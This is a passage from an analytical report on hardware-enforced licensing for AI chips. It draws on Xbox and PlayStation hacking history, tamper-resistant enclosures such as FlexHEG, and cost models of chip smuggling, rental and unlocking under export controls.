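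Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of license check on one chip, some of them quantum-resistant, has a similar effect to requiring both signatures, as long as the attacker must get past most of the checks. It needs more circuitry and much more data. A signature in Petrie's main design takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes at its lowest security level. The authorizer that signs 10 billion licenses a week for a million chips would have to send about 24 terabytes a week instead of 640 gigabytes.

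Chipmakers would also have to find approved components. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) counted only 16 post-quantum implementations with the relevant federal certification as of September. The institute expects the NSA's list of steps to take months to years, partly because some must follow others. For example, an agency must set up a new root of trust before it can issue new certificates.

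The NSA was advising owners who want their equipment to be secure and will replace a router if its signatures can no longer be trusted. If the signatures on compute licenses failed, the authorizer would have to persuade owners to give up chips they could now run without a license.

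## Protecting a device its owner can take apart

New keys and firmware updates can correct a software mistake, but they give little protection against an owner who opens the machine and works on its circuits. For years Microsoft published a list of security "laws", one of which was that once an attacker has free physical access to your computer, "it's not your computer anymore." Weston (2018) quoted the law in *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of slides on security at Microsoft, and added, "We aspire to do more." A compute license has to withstand physical access, because the owner has it from the day the chip arrives.

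### What possession allows

The owner of a device can spend years trying to break its protection in private, and can buy another one if an experiment ruins the first. The maker usually cannot see or stop these attempts, particularly if the device never connects to a network. By contrast, a thief who guesses PINs at a cash machine gets a few tries before the bank blocks the card.

Spare units matter most when an attack takes skill. One group bought several Xbox consoles and scraped a chip down layer by layer to learn its layout, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a survey of attacks on circuit boards, describes an attack of this kind on the Xbox 360's disc drive. Companies later sold kits so that inexperienced owners could repeat it. A spare AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of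 a few hundred, but that would not stop the billion-dollar project Petrie has in mind. Ruining 100 chips at $30,000 each while learning would use 0.3% of its budget.

Having physical possession of a chip helps an attacker more with some goals than with others. Harrison and colleagues separate attacks that have to succeed only once, on the attacker's desk, from attacks that have to keep working after the device goes into service. An attacker needs to extract a secret that many chips share only once, but bypassing a license check means modifying every chip, and the modified chips must then run reliably for months in a hot server.

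The circuit board is also a much easier target than the chips on it. The parts an attacker must handle are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip, and a board has at most thousands of them, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. A careful designer therefore treats everything outside the chip as untrusted. The chip encrypts the data it sends out and checks a signature on the data that comes back, so an attacker on the board learns nothing useful and has to attack the chip itself.

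### Three generations of Xbox

Microsoft's game consoles are about as close as copy protection comes to a controlled experiment. The same company made three designs for similar customers, and its engineers knew how each design had failed when they made the next. Microsoft had a strong motive to improve the protection because it sold consoles below cost and made its money on games.

The first Xbox, which went on sale in November 2001, stored its secret start-up code, including a key, in a separate chip from the processor. The code crossed the circuit board unencrypted every time the console started. Microsoft assumed the connection between the chips was too fast for amateurs to read, and a custom processor that could keep the code inside would have cost more.

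Andrew Huang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a circuit that could read the Xbox's security key. The work took three weeks and cost about $50, according to a news report reposted on the Vulnerability Development mailing list. Huang published the results in May 2002 as *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, which concluded that a fast connection is not enough protection when anyone can cheaply order custom electronics. Every console contained the same key, so this was a class break, as The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* pointed out. Others soon produced "mod chips", small add-on circuits that let owners play pirated games, BBC News reported.

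Microsoft changed the key and the method of checking the start-up software. Neither change worked, because the new key still crossed the circuit board unencrypted and the new check was also flawed. Part of the problem was that the secret code had to fit into 512 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, which left little room for sound cryptography.

For the Xbox 360, released in November 2005, Microsoft paid for a custom processor with the start-up code inside it. Each console had its own key, and the processor encrypted the most sensitive software before storing it in memory. Tiny fuses in the chip recorded which updates the owner had installed, to prevent a return to older versions.

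These changes addressed most of the first console's weaknesses, but attackers found new ones. Microsoft bought disc drives from several suppliers, and one early model stored its key unprotected, so owners could play copied games without tampering with the processor. By early 2007 hackers had found a serious flaw in the software that supervised the console's other programs, though Microsoft could fix it with an update.

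In August 2011, hackers announced an attack on the Xbox 360 that an update could not fix. It used fault injection, which disturbs a chip electrically so that it makes a mistake, in this case in checking a signature. l33tdawg (2011), in *Xbox 360 claimed to be permanently hacked*, noted that no future update was supposed to be able to block it. Microsoft tried anyway, then redesigned the circuit board several times as attackers adapted to each new version. The last version stopped them, and Harrison and colleagues report that it is widely considered secure against physical attack.

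The Xbox One followed on November 22, 2013. The Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained its design in a talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). Microsoft trusted only one component, a custom chip that it had developed with AMD. The engineers assumed that an attacker could alter anything on the hard drive, in the flash storage or in memory, and could control every electrical contact on the outside of the chip.

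A separate security processor inside the chip handled all the secrets. The main processor could not read them, so a hacker who took it over would not learn the keys, as hackers had done on the Xbox 360. Games and system software ran in separate virtual machines, and the chip encrypted each one's memory with a different key. The disc drive now checked signatures on its own firmware. Microsoft could also replace almost every layer of the software after a break. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not help an attacker read the next.

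3mdeb reports that Chen's team also required an attack to cost more than ten games would, or about $600. Microsoft therefore chose not to defend against people who could modify the silicon itself, because the tools for that cost thousands of dollars and nobody would buy them to save the price of a few games.

Chen claimed that no console had ever gone so long without being hacked, and made the same claim for Sony's PlayStation 4. The PlayStation claim is doubtful, since Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that hackers had defeated the PlayStation 4's restrictions by 2016. The Xbox One held out until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defenses.

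Gaasedelen also used fault injection, against the start-up code fixed permanently in the chip, the one layer Microsoft could not replace. The flaw in Nintendo's Switch was also in code that could not be replaced. The attack works on the 2013 Xbox One but not on the later One S and One X. Pure Xbox describes it as very difficult and says it requires several hardware changes. Weston's slides listed protection against this type of attack as a feature of the Xbox One X.

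| Console | Released | First lasting public break of the hardware | Time from release to break | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | about six months | A shared secret crossed the circuit board unencrypted |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | nearly six years | Fault injection defeated a signature check |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | March 2026 | over twelve years | Fault injection defeated the permanent start-up code |

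The table makes the Xbox 360 look more secure than it was, because its owners were playing copied games through the disc drive long before 2011. The improvement from the first console to the third is still very large, and most of it probably came from the decision to distrust everything outside one chip. Kotaku suggests another reason, that fewer people wanted to break the Xbox One because Microsoft had let owners run their own software on it in a developer mode since 2016.

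If an attack on a $30,000 AI chip had to cost more than the chip, the threshold would be fifty times the one in Microsoft's ten-game rule. Attackers with that much to spend could afford the silicon-level tools that Microsoft did not plan to defend against, so the Xbox One's twelve-year record is no evidence of how a chip would withstand them.

### How many attacks good design would have stopped

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, including attacks on consoles, voting machines, phones and office computers, and some that an American intelligence agency had developed. They sorted them into six classes. Five are failures of design or implementation, such as sending a secret across the board unencrypted or running stored software without checking its signature. The sixth covers attacks that no arrangement of encryption and signatures could stop, such as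 a hidden microphone or a device that destroys the board with high voltage.

The survey found that sound architecture and careful implementation would have prevented most of the attacks. Most of the attacked systems had no such protection, or had protection that was obviously inadequate against someone who could reach the board. Apart from some small embedded processors, the first two Xbox consoles were the only systems in the survey whose makers had seriously tried to resist board attacks with security architecture and failed.

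This is encouraging for anyone designing a compute license, because the necessary techniques already exist and are in commercial use. But the finding depends partly on the survey counting fault injection as an implementation mistake, so that every successful case becomes one that a better implementation would have prevented. The survey also predicted that random delays, together with the removal of signals that help an attacker with timing, would make such attacks nearly impossible to repeat reliably. When it came out in October 2024, it reported that nobody had a working attack on the Xbox One, which had random delays, redundant checks and circuits that monitored for irregular power. One researcher later defeated those protections.

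Harrison and colleagues accept that a state could attack the silicon directly and that a system facing such an attacker also needs defenses inside the chip. They would still secure the board first, because the attacker would then have to attack the chip itself, which is harder.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing is the industry's name for running work in a trusted execution environment, usually on a rented server, with the memory encrypted so that the server's operator cannot read it. The approach is related to the Xbox One's, and Harrison and colleagues note that server processors now also give each virtual machine its own memory key.

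In 2025, researchers defeated the memory protection of server-grade confidential computing with cheap equipment. The processor makers held that such physical attacks were out of scope. That is defensible for a product sold to cloud customers, because a cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and its customers mainly want protection from its software and the other tenants.

The proofs of computation that CNAS wants and the licensing platform that Rohlf suggested would both use these features in a building that the adversary may control. A maker that regards physical attacks as out of scope has not promised to fix the weaknesses they expose, in current or later chips.

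A proof of computation or a location check relies on a secret key that signs the chip's statements, so anyone who extracted the key could sign false ones. An offline license that uses only a public key has no such secret to extract, but the chip must still count its usage accurately and stop when the allowance runs out. A feature designed to keep data private does not guarantee either.

The trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in most office computers, has a similar history. Engineers proposed using it to prove to a remote party that a computer was running approved software, for example before that party sent it a protected film. The industry group behind the TPM had said that the early version was not meant to resist tampering with the circuit board. Researchers later demonstrated several ways to defeat it by tampering with the board.

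### Modules that erase their own secrets

Some products are meant to stay secure even when an attacker has them. A hardware security module, for example, is a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks use these modules to check customers' PINs, and companies that issue website certificates use them to sign the certificates.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for equipment of this kind, has four levels. Level 1 demands almost no physical protection, and level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces. At level 3 the module must erase its keys if someone opens its covers. At level 4 the enclosure must detect an attempt to get in from any direction, and the module must also resist fault injection, the method that eventually defeated the Xbox One.

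The usual way to detect an intruder is to wrap the electronics in a mesh of very fine conductors and seal it in resin. A battery runs a small current through the mesh. If a drill or probe cuts or bridges a conductor, the current changes and the module wipes its memory. This counters one advantage of having the device in hand, because a failed attempt destroys what the attacker was trying to obtain.

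A strong enclosure does not protect against a mistake in the software inside it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that someone with limited authority inside a bank could obtain keys from an IBM module certified at the highest level. Without opening the module, they exploited a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied with it, using equipment that cost about $1,000. IBM then corrected the software.

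Certification also often takes more than a year and applies to a particular version of the product. The operators of a licensing scheme that relied on certified modules might have to choose between running firmware with a known flaw and installing a fix that the laboratory had not yet tested.

The owner's motives differ too. A bank wants its module to work and is protecting itself against thieves and dishonest employees. If the module erases its keys, the bank is inconvenienced but restores them from a backup. The owner of a restricted AI chip would be happy to lose the license check as long as the chip still ran.

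### A sealed enclosure for an AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal would put a similar enclosure around AI chips. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set two requirements. Even very sophisticated tampering should not bypass the check without leaving the chip permanently unusable, and governments should be able to change the rules without anyone replacing the hardware.

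*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this would work. Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against rules such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement for a valid license. Ideally the guarantee processor's design would be open, so that the countries subject to the rules could inspect it.

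If sensors detect tampering, both chips erase their secrets, including the key that signs the chip's statements. The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The 2024 memo also suggested nanothermite, a material that burns at a very high temperature. An offline license needs the option to disable the chip, because a chip that stores only a public key could lose all its secrets and still compute.

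*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates the guarantee processor from the enclosure, partly so that different parties can design and make them. A government that distrusts an American chipmaker might accept a processor that the government itself helped to build. The paper also suggests a certification process like that of FIPS 140-3.

Making a chip destroy itself when someone tampers with it raises the attacker's costs. Suppose each attempt to open an enclosure costs *a* in labor and equipment, succeeds with probability *s*, and destroys a chip worth *V* if it fails. Each unlocked chip then costs an average of *a*/*s* + *V*(1 − *s*)/*s* on top of its purchase price. The first term covers labor and equipment for all attempts, including failures, and the second is the value of the ruined chips.

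With invented figures of $5,000 per attempt and $30,000 per destroyed chip, an attacker who succeeds one time in ten pays $320,000 per unlocked chip. One who succeeds half the time pays $40,000, and one who succeeds nine times in ten pays about $8,900. Self-destruction is therefore a very strong deterrent to beginners but a weak one to experts, and an owner with many spare chips can become an expert by practicing on them. At $8,900 each, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $89 million, which the billion-dollar project could afford.

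The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari found none for hardware-enforced licensing the following April. In their report on a workshop of hardware security and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

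The enclosures that banks use hold small, slow computers. A typical security module draws a few tens of watts and can lose its heat through a layer of resin. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and nearly all of that must leave through the wall of the enclosure as heat. At 700 watts, every 0.01 °C per watt of thermal resistance added between the chip and its cooler makes the chip 7 °C hotter, so even a thin layer of sensors there matters. Designers could make the metal cooling plate one wall of the enclosure, but the sensors would have to protect that wall too, and keep working as the chip heats up and cools down.

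AI chips also fail often. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced more than half to the GPUs or their memory. Technicians usually replace the whole module when a GPU fails, and they could still do so if each enclosure held only one module. The maker would then have to scrap the failed unit or keep an authorized way of opening it, which it would have to guard as carefully as a signing key.

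A single enclosure could instead hold all eight GPUs of a server. This would require buying fewer enclosures and would put the connections between the chips inside, where an attacker could not reach them. But a technician could no longer replace one faulty GPU without breaking the seal. Each attempt would also target eight chips at once, so in the example above, an attacker who succeeds half the time would pay about $31,000 per unlocked chip instead of $40,000.

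The sensors need power even when the chip has none, for example in a warehouse or on a ship. The FlexHEG memo proposes batteries, or power supplied throughout the journey, as with refrigerated goods. It also suggests a fail-safe that destroys the chip when the sensors lose power. This would prevent an attacker from disabling the sensors by waiting for the battery to die, but an honest owner who left a crate of spare chips in storage too long would lose all of them.

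False alarms would be more common than forgotten crates. If one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip by mistake each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and designers have little evidence for deciding how sensitive to make them. Harrison and colleagues found few physical measurements of how much a realistic attack disturbs a circuit, and knew of no comprehensive study of how much ordinary variation in manufacturing and surroundings affects the sensors.

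The enclosure may not be the largest expense. If it added $1,000 to the price of each chip (another invented figure), equipping 100,000 chips would cost $100 million, or about 3% of the chips' price. Heat that slowed the chips, or a few more days of interrupted training each year, could easily cost an owner as much. A simpler seal that only recorded an intrusion would not destroy chips by mistake, but someone would have to come and inspect it.

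## What attackers wanted and what they could spend

Whether anyone would pay $8,900 or $320,000 to unlock an AI chip depends on what they would get. Most people who broke earlier protections wanted something small, such as a free game or a console that ran their own programs, and few had much to spend. A laboratory with no legal access to AI chips would want far more and might have a billion dollars to spend.

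### Hobbyists who wanted to run their own software

In December 2010, at a conference in Berlin, a group of console hackers called fail0verflow gave a talk on why game consoles get hacked. They argued that skilled hobbyists who wanted to run their own software, especially Linux, had done most of the difficult work on earlier consoles, and that pirates had mostly reused the results. Shutting out the hobbyists gave the people most able to break a console's protection a reason to do it.

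The first Xbox fits this account. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Michael Robertson offered $200,000 in prizes for getting Linux to run on it, and volunteers succeeded within months.

The group's main example was Sony's PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006 and let its owners install Linux. For three years nobody publicly broke its protection. Sony left Linux out of a new, slimmer model in September 2009, and on April 1, 2010, it released an update that removed Linux from the older consoles too. Owners could refuse the update, but then they could not play online or use games that needed newer system software. Less than nine months later, at the Berlin conference, fail0verflow showed that Sony had been signing its software incorrectly. The signature method needs a new random number each time, and Sony had kept using the same one, so anyone could calculate the private key. (Petrie's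 main design for compute licenses uses the same family of signatures, so an authorizer would have to avoid the same mistake billions of times a week.)

The timing suggests that removing Linux provoked the break, and the group said it wanted to get Linux running on every PlayStation 3. But there are other explanations. In January 2010, before the update, the American hacker George Hotz had already published a way to take control of the console's most protected software. Linux had kept hobbyists content, but Hotz, who was one of them, used it as the starting point for his method, and Sony cited security when it removed the feature.

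Pirates were also at work. In August 2010 a device that let owners play copied games went on sale, and its sellers wanted money. Each break also let the next group see more of the system, which would have sped up later breaks whatever Sony did about Linux. Only a few people had the skill to break the system, and several members of fail0verflow had spent the preceding years on Nintendo's Wii.

The Xbox One offers a second test. From 2016 it had a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, and hackers did not defeat it until 2026. The PlayStation 4 came out the same month with a similar processor but no such mode, and hackers had defeated it by 2016. The motive theory predicts this difference.

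However, the Xbox One had no developer mode for its first two and a half years and nobody broke it then either, whereas the first Xbox had lasted about six months. Better engineering probably explains that early period. After 2016, pirates also had less reason to attack the console, because Microsoft began releasing its own new Xbox games for Windows too, and games are easier to copy on a PC. Removing the hobbyists' motive probably helps, but we can't tell from these two consoles how much of the twelve years it accounts for.

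For AI chips, the lesson is to leave harmless users alone where possible. Ansari describes a RAND proposal called Fixed Set, in which an AI chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other approved chips. The limit would affect a laboratory that wanted to join 10,000 chips together, but a university with eight GPUs would never notice it, so its students would have no reason to attack it. The proposal's weakness is that developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by the ordinary internet.

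A compute license that applied to every chip would affect more people. Few hobbyists can afford a new data-center GPU, but used ones become cheap. If an owner's chip stopped working because the authorizer had shut down or lost interest in old chips, many engineers would share the owner's grievance. The authorizer could avoid this by issuing permanent licenses for chips too old to matter.

Sony's update also shows the risk of changing the rules after the sale. The US Air Force had bought more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles to build a Linux supercomputer. It could keep its consoles on the old software, but it could no longer count on buying replacements that ran Linux. A company whose license terms changed after it bought AI chips would be in much the same position.

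Sony could have removed fail0verflow's motive by restoring Linux, and it would have lost little by doing so. An export rule exists to keep computing away from certain buyers, such as the laboratory that the license is meant to stop, so an authorizer can't remove their motive without giving up the rule.

### What each kind of attacker can spend

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial companies that want to avoid license costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for mistakes in software, and Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot, properly enforced, could in principle deal with them. The second is well-funded non-government groups in countries that tolerate them. They could also attack some chips physically with equipment anyone can buy, though not on an industrial scale. The third is states, which have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit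 its circuits.

Petrie has in mind a secret project with a budget of a billion dollars and 10,000 chips. That works out to $100,000 a chip, though Petrie doesn't calculate this figure. The project could spend that much on unlocking each chip only if it already had the chips, for example because it stole them. If it had to buy them, it would have much less to spend.

Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. The B300 is one of Nvidia's current data-center GPUs, and a server holds eight. At the highest asking price, a chip costs about $425,000 in China, compared with roughly $80,000 in the United States. If the project could buy 10,000 locked chips at the American price, it would have $200 million left, or $20,000 a chip, to unlock them, run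 them and pay its staff.

### When unlocking pays

An attacker who can afford to unlock chips may still have something better to do with the money. Suppose the attacker wants *N* chips. Finding the method costs *F* once, applying it costs *m* per chip, and *s* is what the attacker saves on each chip compared with the cheapest other way to get the same computing. Unlocking pays if

*F*/*N* + *m* < *s*

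The saving *s* is the price of the alternative minus the price of a locked chip. If a locked chip costs $80,000 and a smuggled chip with no lock costs $425,000, *s* is $345,000. This overstates the attacker's saving, because a smuggler would charge extra for locked chips too. The figures in the two examples below are invented, except for the prices that Ferreira reported.

In the first example, the attacker finds a class break, such as a software flaw in every chip. Finding it costs $100 million, and using it costs $500 a chip. For 10,000 chips, the total cost is $10,500 a chip, a small fraction of the $345,000 saved on each. The attack would save money even for a buyer of 300 chips.

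In the second, the attacker has to work on every chip. Setting up the laboratory costs $20 million, each attempt costs $5,000, and half the attempts ruin the chip. Each success therefore costs $90,000 on average, with $10,000 for two attempts and $80,000 for one ruined chip. Spread over 10,000 chips, the setup adds $2,000 each, which brings the total to $92,000 per chip. This also pays, but the result is far more sensitive to *s*. If *s* fell below $90,000, the attacker would lose money on any number of chips, because *m* alone would exceed the saving.

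An attack can also be profitable and still cost more than the attacker can afford. Petrie's billion-dollar project would pay $170,000 for each chip it bought and unlocked by hand, so after building the laboratory it could have about 5,800 chips. That is more than the 2,350 chips without locks it could buy at $425,000 each, but well short of 10,000. With a class break, it could unlock all 10,000 and have about $95 million left.

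A company entitled to a license can apply for one instead of unlocking a chip. Unlocking the chip would save it only the fee and the paperwork, so a modest lock is enough for Ansari's first tier.

*N* may also be much larger than one laboratory's stock, because a business could sell an unlocking method and spread *F* over all its customers, as SlySoft did with its disc-copying software. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so someone there could perhaps sell unlocking openly too. The customers would then include many companies too small to find a flaw themselves.

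The rule assumes the attacker wants computing at the lowest price, but a state might pay more for chips that nobody abroad can switch off, or because no other source can supply enough. If there is no alternative, *s* is whatever the computing is worth to the attacker, which could be far more than the price of a chip.

### Other ways to get the same computing

The simplest alternative is to buy chips that have no lock, and at present no AI chip has one. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought computing equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. One started from indictments and news reports of chips that went missing on the way to lawful buyers, and scaled them up by assuming that about a quarter of such cases come to light. This gave about 530,000. The other multiplied the number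 of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has seen.

In November 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). This leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to fit US rules. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the data center, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, but many of the chips are newer models that do more work for the same power, and the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the total.

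Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared public trade statistics in *No Red Flags* and found that China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of the gap exists because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that a good share were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these AI servers at $11 billion or more in 2026.

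Anyone who required locks on new chips would have to wait for these older ones to wear out or become outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such features would take four years to become widespread, on top of the time needed to develop them. Until then, a laboratory could often avoid the lock by buying an older model. In December 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported that dealers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers and that buyers were turning to the H200, the H100 and even the A100 from 2020.

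The second alternative is renting, which would let a Chinese company use restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data center without importing any. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US government had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

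Grunewald's main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later reported that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered China under the licenses the United States began allowing in December 2025.

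A new US rule restricted the renting of computing power from November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

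Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers with American parent companies.

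The market reacted within days. The company GPU Mart said the rule had driven a surge in B300 sales, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). 方 reported that the price of renting a B300 in China had risen almost 10% since mid-November, while the American price had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

The rule makes an unlocking method worth more. Renting a chip at $7.19 an hour for three years of constant use costs about $189,000. A chip's owner pays for electricity and space, say $10,000 a year, so renting is comparable to buying a chip for $159,000, and unlocking an $80,000 chip would save $79,000. A laboratory that can no longer rent and must buy from smugglers at the highest asking price would save $345,000 by unlocking a chip instead, more than four times as much.

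| Cheapest alternative to unlocking | Saving per chip (*s*) | Class break, at $10,500 a chip | Work on each chip, at $92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, as in 2024 and 2025 | $40,000 to $80,000 | Pays | Does not pay |
| Three years' rental at the American price | $79,000 | Pays | Does not pay |
| Smuggled chips at the highest asking price of November 2026 | $345,000 | Pays | Pays |

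The last row depends on an asking price, and dealers with no stock can quote any price. Even so, each time governments close off an alternative, attackers can justify spending more to break the lock, so a lock that is strong enough while renting is easy may be too weak once renting becomes hard.

Patel and colleagues, who wrote before the rule came out and opposed some of the stricter proposals, point to another drawback of closing this route. When Chinese laboratories rent abroad, they argue, the United States can monitor their work and cut off access almost instantly. This achieves most of what a compute license is supposed to, without new hardware. An objection is that nobody was cutting them off, so the laboratories had the computing in the meantime.

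Chips made in China are the third alternative. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates that Huawei will make 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship chip, the Ascend 910C, this year. For training AI, it rates the chip slightly below Nvidia's H20, a weakened model made for the Chinese market, and far below the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Many of the chips still use parts that a Taiwanese manufacturer made before the controls tightened. A laboratory would need several of these chips to match one B300, plus engineers to adapt its software.

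Chinese chips can still limit *s* without matching Nvidia's, as long as they are good enough that breaking a foreign lock seems not worth the trouble. According to 方, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 budgets toward Chinese chips. Ansari cites a game theory model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones let people go on evading them. A lock that worked perfectly might therefore speed up the rival's chip industry too.

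Chips can also reach China legally. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licenses for exporting chips up to the level of the H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips, many times the number Grunewald thinks has arrived.

Finally, a laboratory wants computing mainly to produce models. Ansari notes that developers can train a new model on the output of a stronger one, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. Anyone who can get close to the model they want this way has less reason to pay for unlocked, smuggled or rented chips.

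### How AI changes the cost of an attack

AI mainly lowers *F*, the cost of finding a method. Much of that cost used to be the salaries of specialists who spent months turning a compiled program back into readable code and then searching it for mistakes. By 2026, AI systems can do a large part of both jobs. Their discoveries in cryptography, which prompted Anthropic and OpenAI's December 5 announcement, suggest that the mathematics behind a lock is now vulnerable to them too.

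If AI cut the cost of the class break in the example from $100 million to $10 million, and *s* were $60,000, a buyer would need about 170 chips to break even on unlocking, instead of about 1,700. The cost of working on each chip would fall much less, since someone still has to handle each chip and some attempts still ruin it. AI therefore widens the gap between the two kinds of lock and strengthens the case for designs that require physical work on every chip.

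Defenders can use the same tools, and they have an advantage because the chipmaker has the complete design and can search it before anyone else sees the product. If flaws become easier to find, friendly researchers will also find more of them, and an attacker will have more trouble keeping a flaw secret for years.

The chipmaker, however, has to find flaws in the unchangeable parts of a chip before production starts. A chip sold in 2027 and still useful in 2033 would have to withstand attacks using the AI systems of 2033, but its maker could test it only with those of 2027. The maker can fix firmware later through updates, but only for owners who install them.

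## Detecting misuse instead of preventing it

Once someone defeats a license check, the chip runs for as long as its owner likes. A rule can also rely on detection, where the owner is able to misuse the chip but somebody is likely to find out and respond. Detection can be useful even if each check works only one time in ten, a rate that would make a lock worthless. Suppose a quarterly check has a one in ten chance of exposing a company that has moved its chips to a forbidden country. If the checks are independent, the company has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of escaping all twelve over three years.

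Detection deters only people with something to lose. Cheating pays when the gain *G* is greater than *pL*, where *p* is the probability of detection and *L* is what the cheater loses if detected. At the highest asking price reported in November 2026, a dealer could make up to $345,000 on each B300 resold in China, or $34.5 million on 100 of them. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $172.5 million to deter the dealer. A cloud company that plans to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips over the next few years has that much to lose, but a shell company, which exists only on paper to hide the real buyer, does not.

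### Microsoft's bans on modified consoles

An Xbox 360 with a disc drive altered to play copied games otherwise ran normally. But to play against other people over the internet, the owner had to connect to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, and Microsoft could then look for signs of alteration.

In November 2009, Microsoft banned a large number of altered consoles from Xbox Live at once, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a game that many people bought mainly to play online. Press reports put the number at 600,000, and some as high as a million. Microsoft confirmed only that it had banned a small percentage of its 20 million members, which is consistent with either figure.

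A banned console still played games, including copied ones, but only offline. The threat of a ban could deter players because only Microsoft could supply the online network, and those who cared about online matches stood to lose more than they saved on a copied game. But a banned player could get back online by buying another console for about $200, so the penalty was modest, and it is not clear how many people it deterred. Players who never went online had almost nothing to lose, and Microsoft could not detect their consoles anyway.

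An AI chip can compute without Nvidia's network, so a laboratory with smuggled chips is in much the same position as a player who never went online. A cloud company is more like the online player because it depends on Nvidia for its next delivery of chips.

### Seals and the people who check them

Misuse can leave physical evidence, such as a broken tamper-evident seal. For AI chips, a seal could go on a server's case or on the enclosure around a single chip, and it would cost far less than an enclosure that destroys the chip when tampered with.

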